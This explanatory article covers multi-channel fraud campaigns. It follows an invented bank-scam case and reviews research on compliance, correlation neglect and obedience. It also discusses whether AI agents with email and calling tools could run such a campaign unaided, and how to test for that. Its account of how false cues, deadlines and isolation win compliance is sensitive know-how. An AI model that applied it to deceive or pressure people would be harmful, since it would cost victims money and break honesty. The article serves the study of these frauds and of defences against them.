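# AI systems and multi-channel manipulation: how coordinated messages win compliance, how to test models for it, and what protects people

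## What a multi-channel manipulation campaign is

A multi-channel manipulation campaign is a planned series of contacts that reach one person through two or more channels, such as text message, phone and email, to get that person to comply with a single request. Fraudsters run such campaigns to get money, passwords or access to accounts. The contacts support one another, so a call seems to confirm a text and an email seems to confirm the call. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write the messages and, in some products, place phone calls. This raises the question of whether a model could run a whole campaign with no person directing it.

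### A typical case

The following case is invented, but it resembles those that banks and police warn about. Ruth has £9,000 in savings. One afternoon she receives a text message in her bank's name about a £640 payment she does not recognise. Ten minutes later her phone rings. The caller says he is from the bank's fraud team, mentions the £640 before she does, and tells her that someone is emptying her account and that she has very little time. While they are talking, an email arrives with the bank's logo and a case number. The caller then asks her to move her savings to a new account, which he says the bank has opened to protect them but which belongs to the fraudsters.

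Each message adds different cues, which are features that make a request seem genuine or urgent. The text gives the bank's name and a problem. The call adds a live voice, a job title, a deadline and knowledge of the payment. Knowing about the payment doesn't prove that the caller is from the bank, because whoever sent the text also knew the amount, but to Ruth it seems like something only the bank could know. The email adds the look of an official record.

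Only the call contains a request, so someone who judged the text or the email alone might find little to object to.

Ashraf (2026), in *Synthetic Trust Attacks*, sorts such cues into five categories: familiar voices and faces, signs of institutional authority, details that fit the target's situation, the apparent agreement of other people, and marks of where content came from. Ruth's case relies mainly on institutional cues (logo, title, case number) and one detail that fits her situation, the £640. She has never met anyone from the fraud team, so the caller has no familiar voice to imitate.

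### Compliance and persuasion

Compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not one's beliefs have changed. The psychologists Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define it as acquiescence to a request. The request may be explicit or implied, but the target recognises that someone is urging her to respond in a certain way. Ruth complies at the moment she makes the transfer. (Some psychologists use the word more narrowly, for outward agreement that hides private dissent.)

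Persuasion is broader than manipulation and covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does through communication, whether or not it succeeds. Advertisements, sermons and a doctor's advice are all examples.

People often act against their beliefs. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an experimenter in a lab coat told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Many obeyed even though they opposed the orders in both feeling and attitude, as Cialdini and Goldstein note.

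A fraud victim can likewise pay while still doubting the caller, and this need not be foolish. Suppose Ruth considers only the two outcomes the caller has described: she loses £9,000 if he is genuine and she refuses, or if he is a fraud and she agrees. Agreeing then looks better if she thinks he is more likely than not to be genuine, even if she has a great deal of doubt. Now suppose he asks only for a £200 fee to secure the account. Let *p* be the probability she gives to his being genuine. Refusing costs her £9,000 × *p* on average, and agreeing costs £200 whether he is genuine or not, so agreeing looks better whenever *p* is above 200/9,000, or about 2%, even if she is almost sure that the call is a fraud.

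The calculation leaves out a third option, the independent check. Ruth could hang up and ring the number printed on her bank card. That would take a few minutes and settle the matter, which is why the deadline is so useful to the caller. Ashraf calls it "decision compression" when someone deliberately reduces the time and the contact routes that a victim has for checking.

For fraud, then, compliance is the outcome to measure. A study that asked Ruth only how much she believed the caller could record the attempt as a failure even though she lost her savings. It could also record a success when someone believed the story completely but never acted on it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, measured belief and compliance separately.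 Participants rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100, talked to an AI model or read information cards, and then rated their belief again. The researchers then asked them to commit to an action in principle and, after that, to commit money.

### Manipulation, deception and coercion

Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe a rational persuader as someone who is open about the goal and offers facts and reasons that the target can examine, while a manipulator circumvents or weakens the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting information. A real bank employee might ring Ruth about the £640 and suggest that she call back on the number printed on her card. He would also be trying to change what she does, but she could check what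 he told her and find that it was true.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes it by its relation to rational persuasion, deception and coercion, and finds that the field still lacks a broad theory of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as a form of trickery, or as a form of pressure.

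Trickery describes the false text and the invented case number well, but it describes nagging and emotional blackmail poorly, because their target may hold no false belief. Pressure covers both of those, as well as the caller's deadline. The Encyclopedia includes an example from the medical ethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King, in which a patient takes a drug without being convinced that he should, because refusing would upset the doctor. But pressure is a poor description of Ruth's email, which she could ignore without penalty. Most writers who discuss pressure treat it as one kind of manipulation among several.

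The idea that manipulation bypasses reason has a different problem. Taken literally, it covers very little besides hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people popularly imagine them. It would leave out Ruth's case, because she is thinking throughout the call. If we broaden the idea to include every non-rational influence, it covers dressing smartly for a job interview, which hardly anyone would call manipulation.

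One answer, from the philosopher Massimo Renzo, is that a manipulator uses the target's capacity to reason in order to make it go wrong (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses this view). This describes Ruth fairly well. She notices that three messages agree and that the caller knows about the payment, and she concludes that he is probably genuine. That would be a fair inference if the messages were independent, but one group arranged for them to agree. "Getting around" her reasoning should therefore include giving her false evidence and leaving her no time to think. It is still difficult for accounts of this type to specify which reasons count, since people have moral, prudential and other reasons for what they do. This seldom matters in a bank fraud, because on any view Ruth has no good reason to give her savings to a stranger.

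Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation, and all three of Ruth's messages are deceptive. People can also manipulate without deceiving. A relative who rings Ruth every evening and makes her feel guilty until she lends him money may never tell her anything untrue. A test that searched messages only for false statements would miss his manipulation and much of the effect of a deadline.

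Coercion changes a person's options. A mugger, for example, removes the option of keeping your money and staying unhurt. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that manipulation leaves the options as they were and perverts the way a person decides among them. Ruth's caller fits this description. Nothing would happen to her savings if she hung up, but he falsely warns her of a danger and claims to be protecting her from it. He would be coercing her if he threatened to harm her himself, for example by publishing private photographs of her unless she paid him.

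Some frauds fall between deception and coercion. A fake police officer who threatens arrest has no power to arrest anyone, so the victim's real options are unchanged, but she believes they have narrowed. The threat is a deception, though to her it may feel exactly like real coercion.

### More channels, more sources, more messages

The number of messages, the number of channels and the number of apparent sources (the people or organisations the messages seem to come from) tend to rise together in a campaign, and studies often confuse them. Ruth received three messages through three channels, all apparently from her bank. Small changes to her case could alter one of these numbers without altering the others.

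| Version of the case | Messages | Channels | Apparent sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three texts from the "bank" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| A text, a call and an email from the "bank" | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Texts from the "bank", the "police" and the "phone company" | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A text from the "bank", a call from the "police", an email from the "phone company" | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The same fraudsters stand behind every message in all four rows.

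Suppose a researcher finds that people who receive Ruth's full sequence are more likely to comply than people who receive only the text. The extra channels might explain the difference, but so might repetition, a live voice, or the extra time the caller has to argue. To isolate the effect of the channel, the researcher would have to vary only the channel and keep the number of messages, their content and their apparent source the same. That is hard to do, because a phone call always carries things that a text cannot, such as tone of voice and the awkwardness of hanging up on someone.

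A count of channels can miss important parts of a manipulation campaign, as a fraud in Hong Kong in January 2024 shows. A finance worker joined a video conference with what appeared to be senior colleagues and authorised transfers of about HK$200 million (roughly US$25.6 million). The fraudsters had assembled the conference from pre-recorded deepfakes, which are AI-generated imitations of real people's faces and voices. Ashraf, who proposes a scheme for coding such incidents, records the sequence as email, then video conference, then messaging, with two switches of channel. But the most persuasive part was probably the agreement among several apparent colleagues, which took place within the video conference. The scheme marks that agreement with a "social proof" tag, separate from the count of switches, and records only the most senior identity impersonated.

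Ashraf also predicts that incidents with two or more switches will leave victims less time to decide. This is a hypothesis, and the paper codes only the Hong Kong case, as a pilot. Even if a larger set of incidents showed the pattern, the switches might not be the cause, because gangs organised enough to use three channels may also tend to set tight deadlines.

### What an AI agent can reach

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. It produces text, and many current models also produce speech or images. By itself, a model could draft the email to Ruth but not send it.

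An AI agent is a language model connected to memory and tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps. The tools are other software, such as a web browser, an email account or a phone line. At each step, the model receives the goal and a record of what has happened so far, then produces the next action. The surrounding software carries out that action and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. Memory matters as much as tools in a manipulation campaign, because the text messages, calls and emails have to be consistent with one another.

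Consumers can now buy agents with several of these connections. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them to the $20 tier on 2 December. They can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, an agent notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. This errand is harmless, but a manipulation campaign also requires watching for an occasion, gathering facts and then contacting someone with a request.

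Agents can also make phone calls, with restrictions that differ among the main products (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Meta's Muse calls businesses in the United States for paying subscribers. Google's Gemini does the same from the user's own number on eligible Pixel phones, and the user can follow a live transcript and take over. Grok Bot can also call private individuals who have consented, and Anthropic's Claude can place calls through other companies' connectors. However, the caller may be a person even when the call is made through an AI product. Contractors placed some of Muse's calls, according to internal posts that Reuters saw (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*).

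In Ruth's case, these tools can search for public information about her, send the email, and keep the records needed to make the story consistent. They could technically place the call too, but the products' rules don't allow it, because Ruth is neither a business nor a person who has agreed to hear from an AI. Those rules protect the person who receives the call, while approval steps mostly protect the user. When ChatGPT asks its user to approve a purchase, it protects the user's money, but in a fraud the user would be the fraudster, who would simply approve. Getting a wary person to move her savings is also much harder than sending an email or placing a call, and we can't tell from a list of product features whether an agent could do it.

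Three questions therefore need evidence. Does coordinating messages across channels raise compliance more than a single good message would, after accounting for the extra messages and apparent sources? Can an AI system by itself run a campaign like the one against Ruth, from the first contact to the final request, and recover when she hesitates or asks something unexpected? Which measures reduce the harm, whether they apply to the model, the company that runs it, phone networks and banks, or the habits of the person who answers the phone?

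## Why agreeing messages from several channels convince people

It is reasonable to trust several agreeing messages more than one when they have separate origins. If each message is more likely to arrive when a request is genuine, each should raise the target's confidence a little further. In a manipulation campaign, the messages all come from the same people, so the target counts the same evidence several times.

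### What three agreeing cues are worth

The likelihood ratio is a measure of how strongly a cue supports the idea that a contact is genuine:

likelihood ratio = P(cue if the contact is genuine) ÷ P(cue if the contact is fraudulent)

A ratio of 5 means the cue is five times as likely to appear when the contact is genuine as when it is not. A cue with a ratio of 1 doesn't help tell the two cases apart. We update a belief by writing it as odds and multiplying by the ratio.

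Suppose Ruth begins with a 5% probability that a contact in her bank's name is genuine, which is odds of 1 to 19. One cue that is five times as likely to appear if the contact is genuine as if it is fake raises the odds to 5 to 19, or about 21%. Three independent cues of the same strength multiply the original odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, raising them to 125 to 19, or about 87%.

Suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 contacts are genuine and 19,000 are fraudulent, and that each of three cues appears in half of the genuine contacts and a tenth of the fraudulent ones. If the cues occur independently, all three appear in 125 genuine contacts and 19 fraudulent ones, so 87% of the contacts with all three cues are genuine. If one sender produces all three cues, so that they always appear together, they appear in 500 genuine contacts and 1,900 fraudulent ones. Only 21% of those contacts are genuine, the same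 share as for a single cue.

Real cases can fall between these figures. If the bank is still twice as likely as a fraudster to produce each later cue, perhaps because the cue is hard to fake, the combined ratio is 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 and the probability is about 51%. Tools that make voices and documents easier to imitate make these later cues weaker evidence. If fraudsters are more likely than banks to follow a text with a call and an email within the hour, the later messages should make Ruth more suspicious.

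Whether the gap between 21% and 87% matters depends on the request. Double counting pushes Ruth's estimate past 50%, the point at which moving her £9,000 starts to look better than refusing if she never thinks of checking. It would make no difference to the £200 fee, which already looks worth paying at 2%.

### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating reports that share one origin as if they were independent evidence. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested for it in a laboratory where nobody was trying to deceive the participants. They paid the participants, most of them students at the University of Bonn, for accurate guesses of how many items an imaginary container held.

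Four computers, A to D, each produced an estimate that was right on average. One group of participants saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages, each of A's estimate and one other computer's. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can use the averages to work out the other three. Everyone knew exactly how the computers produced the numbers and had to pass a quiz on it before starting.

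In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their mean, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who averaged those would guess 9.88, because all four numbers include A's high estimate of 12. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

The researchers turned each guess into a neglect score, which we can write as:

neglect = (guess − mean of the original estimates) ÷ (mean of the messages − mean of the original estimates)

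A score of 0 means the participant fully corrected for the overlap, and a score of 1 means they ignored it. Each person's overall score was the median across ten rounds. Enke and Zimmermann report a median of 0.68 for the group with correlated messages and 0.05 for the group with uncorrelated ones. When they tripled the stakes, participants spent longer on the task, but the medians barely changed, at 0.65 and 0.02. Most people corrected either almost completely or hardly at all, which the median doesn't show.

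The neglect disappeared in a much simpler version with only two computers, where participants saw A's estimate and the average of A and B. The median score fell to 0.00. This result may overstate how well people understood the problem, because the average was the right answer and they could just copy it. But when the researchers kept the two computers and increased the number of messages to four, the median rose to 0.25, even though participants could still copy the right answer from one of the messages.

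Another version kept all four computers but added a hint to think carefully about what the averaging step did to the numbers, and the median score was 0.09. People seem able to correct for a shared source once they notice it, and they notice it less often when there are more messages to consider. Participants generally had no trouble with a different kind of distortion. When the researchers multiplied three of the estimates by 1.5 and told participants so, the median score was 0.00.

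These results suggest that help for someone in Ruth's position should give her fewer things to think about and draw her attention to the messages' common origin. Asking her "Could one person have sent all of these?" would be better than reminding her how much money she could lose. The question would have to reach her in the right setting, though. Enke and Zimmermann caution that pointing out a correlation in one context may not help people in another.

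Their participants also had an advantage over a fraud victim, because they knew where every number came from. Ruth can at least see that all three messages name her bank, so they would share a sender whether genuine or fake. If they appeared to come from her bank, the police and her phone company, she would first have to suspect a connection.

### Several sources and one repeated voice

Apparent agreement among different people can make the same arguments more persuasive. In experiments published in 1981, the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty found that three good arguments from three speakers persuaded students more than the same three arguments from one speaker, which is known as the multiple-source effect. They proposed that listeners think harder about an argument when a new person presents it. In line with this, the advantage disappeared when the researchers distracted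 the listeners, and weak arguments became less persuasive when they came from several people.

In 1987, Harkins and Petty returned to the effect and found that it depends on the sources being independent. Three speakers lost their advantage when participants learned that the speakers had pooled their views as a committee, unless the researchers described the members as having different perspectives.

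This seems to conflict with the Bonn experiments, where people double-counted a source they knew was shared, but the tasks were different. Harkins and Petty's participants only had to understand that the speakers had conferred, while those in Bonn had to work out how much the numbers overlapped. Together, the results suggest that people discount a shared origin when it is obvious and easy to allow for.

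One person repeating an opinion can also give the impression that others agree. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, asked 177 students to read comments from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners on preserving open space. Some read three favourable comments from three people, some the same three comments from one person, and some a single comment. The students then estimated how strongly the group and homeowners in general supported the idea.

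| What participants read | Estimated support in the focus group (1 to 7) | Estimated share of homeowners in favour |
|---|---|---|
| One comment from one person | 4.66 | 57% |
| Three comments from one person | 5.43 | 66% |
| Three comments from three people | 6.22 | 72% |

One person repeating an opinion therefore produced about half of the increase that three people did. The pattern was the same among the 137 participants who correctly remembered how many people had spoken, so forgetting doesn't seem to explain it. Weaver and colleagues attribute the effect to familiarity. An opinion that comes to mind easily feels widespread, and people can't tell from that feeling whether one person or three made it familiar. The three comments were worded differently, so participants who read them also had more reasons to consider than those who read one. The study measured estimates of other people's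 opinions, not whether participants would comply with a request such as sending money to a stranger.

People believe repeated statements more than new ones. Marketing researchers Roggeveen and Johar compare two explanations for this. The statements may feel familiar, or people may credit them to different sources and assume that several sources agree. If familiarity explains the effect, three texts should work about as well as a text, a call and an email. If people credit the statements to different sources, changing channels should help, because it makes separate origins easier to imagine. Weaver and colleagues found the effect even in people who knew there was one speaker, which suggests that familiarity is at least part of the explanation.

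### Deadlines, commitment and isolation

A campaign might also succeed for reasons that have little to do with how the target weighs evidence, most obviously time pressure. A person with ten minutes to decide has less time to compare messages and is more likely to rely on surface cues such as a logo or a confident tone. But double counting doesn't require a deadline. Participants in Bonn had five minutes for each round, and those whose answers were about right needed only 2.2 minutes on average.

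Commitment can grow over a series of contacts. By the time the caller asks Ruth to move her savings, she may have confirmed her name, discussed the £640 and thanked him for his help. To refuse then, she would have to admit that she was wrong to cooperate earlier. A single message offers fewer opportunities for these small steps.

Isolation keeps the target away from people who might object. The caller may ask her not to discuss the matter, or keep her on the phone. Even a friend in the room who knows nothing about banking might ask why the bank needs her to move money. Ashraf uses the term "channel contamination" for when the fraud occupies every route a victim could easily use to check.

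These explanations are compatible, and several probably apply to a real campaign. An experiment could still separate them, because they imply different results.

| Mechanism | What we would expect if it matters |
|---|---|
| Double counting | A message that merely confirms the last one raises compliance, until someone points out that one sender could have written both |
| Multiple-source effect | Extra apparent sources help a good story and harm a weak one |
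| Familiarity | Repetition through one channel works about as well as the same number of messages through three |
| Time pressure | Compliance falls if the target has until tomorrow, even though the messages are the same |
| Commitment | Compliance is higher when the target has already done something small for the caller than when she has only received messages |
| Isolation | Compliance falls when another person is present, even if that person brings no new facts or extra time |

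### More messages, more mistakes to notice

One objection is that every extra channel gives the target another chance to notice something wrong. The email might have an odd address, or the caller might not know something the bank would. The messages might also contradict one another.

Suppose each message has a 10% chance of giving the fraud away. About 90% of targets would then miss the fraud after one message, and about 73% would miss it after three, if the chances are independent. For three messages to work better than one, the two extra messages must raise compliance by about 23% among people who don't detect the fraud. If each message has a 30% chance of exposure, compliance in that group must roughly double. More channels are therefore not automatically better, and a clumsy campaign could easily do worse than one good email.

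But the target's chances of noticing a mistake in each message are unlikely to be independent. The same group makes all the mistakes, so someone who overlooks awkward wording in the text may well overlook it in the email too. An added message is therefore less likely to expose the fraud than it would be if the chances were independent. On a live call, the fraudster can also explain away a detail that made the target hesitate. But if a new source makes people think harder, as the multiple-source effect suggests, it should also make them better at noticing a bad story, unless a deadline prevents this. The experiments on added channels can measure only the net effect, because compliance reflects both the extra persuasion and the extra mistakes.

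### Why an independent check is worth more than another message

Suppose Ruth, at 21%, receives one more email confirming the case number. The bank could have sent it if the caller is genuine, but a fraudster's group could have sent it just as easily. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and she should remain at about 21%. A fraudster also decides which messages she receives, so he will never send one that exposes him.

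Ringing the number on her bank card is different because he doesn't control the answer. Suppose bank staff confirm a genuine call 95 times out of 100 and wrongly confirm a fraudulent one 1 time in 100. A confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 95 and raises her estimate of the probability that the call is genuine from 21% to about 96%. If the staff find no record of the call, her estimate falls to about 1%. This works only if she finds the number herself, because a number supplied in the text message would connect her to the same fraudsters, and their confirmation would be no better evidence than the email.

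Checking also greatly reduces Ruth's expected loss. Suppose the caller's own account of the risks is right and there is a 21% chance that he is genuine. Without checking, her best option is to refuse, which loses her £1,875 on average because he might be genuine. If she checks and acts on the answer, her average loss falls to about £165.

Even if she has double-counted the cues and believes the call is 87% likely to be genuine, she should still check. By her own estimate, agreeing immediately would cost her about £1,190 on average, compared with about £400 if she rings the bank first. Correlation neglect therefore can't fully explain why someone in her position would pay without checking. Something else, such as a deadline or isolation, must also make the check seem impossible, unnecessary or too slow. This calculation doesn't show whether people follow call-back rules under such pressure.

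### The Synthetic Trust Attacks model

Ashraf combines many of these ideas in an eight-stage model of AI-assisted fraud. The fraudsters research the target, build a profile of the person they will impersonate and create an imitation of that person's voice or face. They then arrange the channels, apply psychological pressure and limit the target's time and ways to check. In the last two stages, they obtain the money or information and exploit it further, for instance by returning with another request.

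The model is a useful list of things to record about a fraud, but it is not yet evidence about what causes compliance. Ashraf acknowledges that no controlled experiment has tested it and that nobody has measured whether different coders would agree. The only incident coded so far is the Hong Kong video-conference fraud, which is also the paper's main illustration of the model. That incident can show that the stages fit one case, but not that they predict new ones.

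The model comes with four hypotheses. The first links more channel switches to less time for the victim to decide. But the scheme measures the "decision window" from first contact to compliance, so each added contact tends to lengthen it. If a gang prepared a victim for three days and then gave her ten minutes to pay, the window would be recorded as several days. Measuring from the final request to the payment would fit the hypothesis better. The Hong Kong entry also describes the window as both "compressed" and "same-day", although the codebook defines "compressed" as 5 to 30 minutes and "same-day" as 30 minutes to 24 hours.

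The second hypothesis is that compliance is higher in AI-assisted frauds lasting several days than in frauds with a single contact. That comparison changes both the use of AI and the length of the campaign. Reported incidents are also a poor source of compliance rates, because people who ignore a fraudulent call often don't report it. A study would need to count failed attempts as well.

In the other two hypotheses, Ashraf expects fraudsters to forge or corrupt digital labels of origin more often as those labels become common, and to intercept call-backs more often as more organisations require them. Either trend could appear in a large set of incidents, and Ashraf proposes coding at least 100. The coding scheme already has fields for whether the victim tried to verify the request and why the attempt failed, which could help separate time pressure from a compromised contact route. If interception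 becomes common, a phone confirmation will be weaker evidence than the 95-to-1 ratio in Ruth's example, even when the victim has looked up the number herself.

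## Experiments on compliance, from single cues to added channels

Most experiments on compliance change one cue and count how many people do what the researcher asks. They show how much a job title, a deadline or a small first favour adds by itself. Only a few change the channel, or let some people consult a colleague while others decide alone. These are closer to Ruth's case, in which a text and an email backed up the caller, who had good reason to keep her from talking to anyone else.

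### Single cues

Researchers report these effects on two main scales. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread among individuals. The correlation *r* is 0 when a technique makes no difference and 1 when it completely determines who complies. If the groups are equal in size and half of all participants comply, *r* is simply the gap between the groups:

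r = compliance with the technique − compliance without it

An *r* of 0.16 then means that 58% comply with the technique and 42% without it. That difference would give a fraudster 16 more victims in every hundred people approached, so the technique matters even though it explains under 3% of the variation in compliance. Psychologists often calculate that share by squaring *r*.

The largest of these effects comes from unanimous groups. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after actors posing as participants had all given the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in *The power of social influence* (2023) with 210 participants, each in a group with five actors, and 33% of the participants' answers were wrong. Paying people for correct answers reduced this to 25%. When the actors gave opinions on political statements instead,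 participants went along with them 38% of the time. Bond's 2005 meta-analysis of 125 such experiments gives an average *d* of 0.89, equivalent to an *r* of about 0.41.

Asch's experiment measures conformity rather than compliance, because nobody in it asks for anything. Techniques built around a request have smaller effects than Asch found.

| Technique | How it works | Main result |
|---|---|---|
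| Foot-in-the-door | A small request comes before the real one | *r* of about 0.15 to 0.17 |
| Door-in-the-face | The person refuses a large request, then hears a smaller one | 51% agreed, against 34% who heard only the smaller request |
| Low-balling | The terms get worse after the person has agreed | *r* of about 0.16 |
| Scarcity | The offer seems to be running out | A modest rise in people's stated intention to buy |

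The foot-in-the-door figures come from several meta-analyses, and the results of the underlying studies vary widely. In 1983, Beaman and colleagues reported that nearly half of the studies they pooled showed no effect or the opposite effect. The low-balling figure is from a 2015 meta-analysis by Burger and Caputo, who found the technique reliable only under certain conditions, such as when the same person makes both requests. For scarcity, Barton and colleagues combined 416 results in 2022, but they measured the intention to buy, which is easier to change than a purchase.

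The door-in-the-face figures come from a 2021 replication by Genschow and colleagues and show how many people said yes. Feeley and colleagues pooled the research in 2012 and found that the technique increased verbal agreement but had no statistically significant effect on whether people did what they had agreed to do. Ruth's caller also needs her to act, but he is better placed to get her to do it because he stays on the line while she makes the transfer. She has no time between agreeing and acting to change her mind.

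A cue can also reduce compliance. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a phishing field experiment in which researchers emailed 2,624 students at a university in the American Midwest, directing them to a fake login page. Each student received one of 64 versions, which used different combinations of six influence techniques. Appeals to consistency, the principle usually given as the reason foot-in-the-door works, had no effect. Appeals to authority made students significantly less likely to enter their details, perhaps because they had learned to distrust official emails that ask for a password. In another experiment, with 474 students, a message that combined pleasant feelings with uncertainty could make people more susceptible, so phishing emails can exploit emotions other than alarm.

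### Orders from a distance

Milgram's obedience experiments are useful here because he changed where the experimenter was and who else was in the room. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants. Overall, 43.6% continued to the highest switch, marked 450 volts, but the rate varied greatly between conditions.

| What happened | Participants who continued to 450 volts |
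|---|---|
| The experimenter stayed in the room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| He left and gave a phone number where the participant could reach him | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| He left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| He stayed, and two other "participants" urged the real one to obey | 29 of 40 (72.5%) |
| He stayed, and two other "participants" refused to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 (20%) |

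Accounts of Milgram's work often describe the second row as orders by telephone. In Haslam and colleagues' summary of the conditions, the experimenter explained the task in person, told the participant to carry on alone and left his phone number. The conditions being compared therefore differ both in the channel and in whether anyone was watching.

Peers who refused to continue had a much larger effect than peers who urged obedience. After allowing for other differences among conditions, Haslam and colleagues estimated that peers who urged obedience roughly doubled the odds of continuing, a result that just missed statistical significance, while peers who refused cut the odds by more than 90%. Similarly, in Asch's line-judging experiments, a single dissenting ally reduced wrong answers to between 5% and 10%. If fraud works the same way, another voice that agrees with the caller may add only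 a little for someone already inclined to comply, while one sceptical friend in Ruth's kitchen could make a big difference. A fraudster would then have more reason to isolate a target than to add a third or fourth message.

Milgram's numbers call for some caution. He ran the conditions one after another between August 1961 and May 1962, with 20 or 40 people in each, so the groups may have differed to begin with. Recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script, and some participants doubted that the shocks were real. But a recent study also found high obedience. In Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), 36 of 40 participants in the standard role pressed all ten switches on a scale that stopped at 150 volts.

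Nurses in a 1966 experiment by Charles Hofling obeyed far more often than Milgram's distant participants, although they received the order only by phone. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, a man calling himself Dr Smith rang nurses on night duty at a psychiatric hospital and told each of them to give a patient 20 mg of a drug with a labelled maximum daily dose of 10 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. None of the nurses had met him, the drug was not on the ward's approved list, and hospital rules prohibited phone orders for medication. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set off to give the pills, which were inert, before a hidden observer stopped them.

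Interviews afterwards showed that about half of the 21 nurses had not noticed the dose was too high, while the others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and were annoyed when a nurse refused. When Hofling's team described the same situation on paper to 33 other nurses and nursing students, 31 said they would refuse. The two groups differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that asking people what they would do is a poor way to estimate compliance with a fraud.

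In 1977, Rank and Jacobson tried a similar call and got a very different result.

| | Hofling (1966) | Rank and Jacobson (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A doctor the nurses had never met | The name of a real doctor they knew |
| Drug | Unfamiliar (the researchers had invented it) | Valium, which they knew |
| Help | Nobody at hand to ask | Free to consult colleagues |
| Nurses who began to comply | 21 of 22 | 2 of 18 |

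Chance does not plausibly explain the difference, even with so few nurses. The 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 77% to nearly 100% for Hofling's nurses and from about 1% to 35% for Rank and Jacobson's. But three features changed at once. Using the name of a doctor the nurses knew should, if anything, have made the order more convincing, so the fall probably came from the other two changes, or from differences between the hospitals and the decades. A nurse who knew the drug could see for herself that the dose was wrong, and with colleagues nearby she could ask someone the caller did not control.

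JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, credits the opportunity to discuss the decision with others. That fits Milgram's defiant peers, but the experiment can't separate the effect of discussion from that of familiarity with the drug, and colleagues don't always help. In 2020, Delaloye and colleagues ran a simulated emergency in which an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 hospital teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 teams followed it, as Simply Psychology also reports. The members of each team worked side by side, but they were all under the same doctor's authority and the same time pressure. Teams whose members challenged one another less were more likely to follow the order. A colleague is most useful as a check when she is outside the caller's influence and has time to think.

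A distant authority won much less compliance in Milgram's laboratory than in Hofling's hospital. Nurses in the hospital normally took orders by phone, even though the rules prohibited it. The task was one they performed every night, and no patient was screaming in the next room. Milgram's participants had to keep doing something plainly wrong, with nobody there to insist on it. The effect of a phone call therefore seems to depend on whether the target is used to receiving such requests by phone and whether the request looks routine. Ruth's bank does sometimes ring its customers, which helps the caller. But moving all her savings is not routine, which may be why he begins with an ordinary query about a payment.

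### Simulated scams by telephone

Few experiments have tested fraudulent phone calls on people who didn't know they were being studied. Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019), in *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, reported one that used 3,000 work phones of staff and faculty at Arizona State University. Over a week in March 2017, an automatic dialler rang each number with one of ten versions of a recorded call, 300 phones per version. Some versions used the same recording and differed only in the number or name on the display. The recorded caller claimed to be from either the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, or an invented payroll office at the university. Anyone who pressed 1 to continue was then asked for the last four digits of their Social Security number.

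For ethical reasons, the researchers recorded whether a person pressed any digits but not which ones. They counted a person as "possibly tricked" if that person entered at least one digit and did not say afterwards that the call had been unconvincing. Of the people called, 111 (3.7%) met this definition. The rate among people who heard a message must have been higher, because most calls went to voicemail. Of the 256 who pressed 1, 148 (58%) then entered at least one digit.

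The researchers varied the area code, the caller's name on the display, the type of voice, its gender and accent, the organisation, and whether the message threatened a loss or promised a reward. The last column below gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the feature made no difference, corrected for testing seven features at once. Researchers usually treat values under 0.05 as statistically significant.

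| Comparison | Possibly tricked | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|
| University payroll office / IRS | 39 of 600 / 3 of 600 | below 0.001 |
| Toll-free number / Washington number | 12 of 300 / 2 of 300 | 0.041 |
| Female voice / male voice | 10 of 300 / 2 of 300 | 0.099 |
| Recorded human voice / synthetic voice | 6 of 300 / 2 of 300 | 0.47 |
| Threat / reward | 23 of 600 / 19 of 600 | 0.53 |
| Office name on the display / no name | 31 of 300 / 21 of 300 | 0.59 |
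| American accent / Indian accent | 6 of 300 / 3 of 300 | 0.63 |

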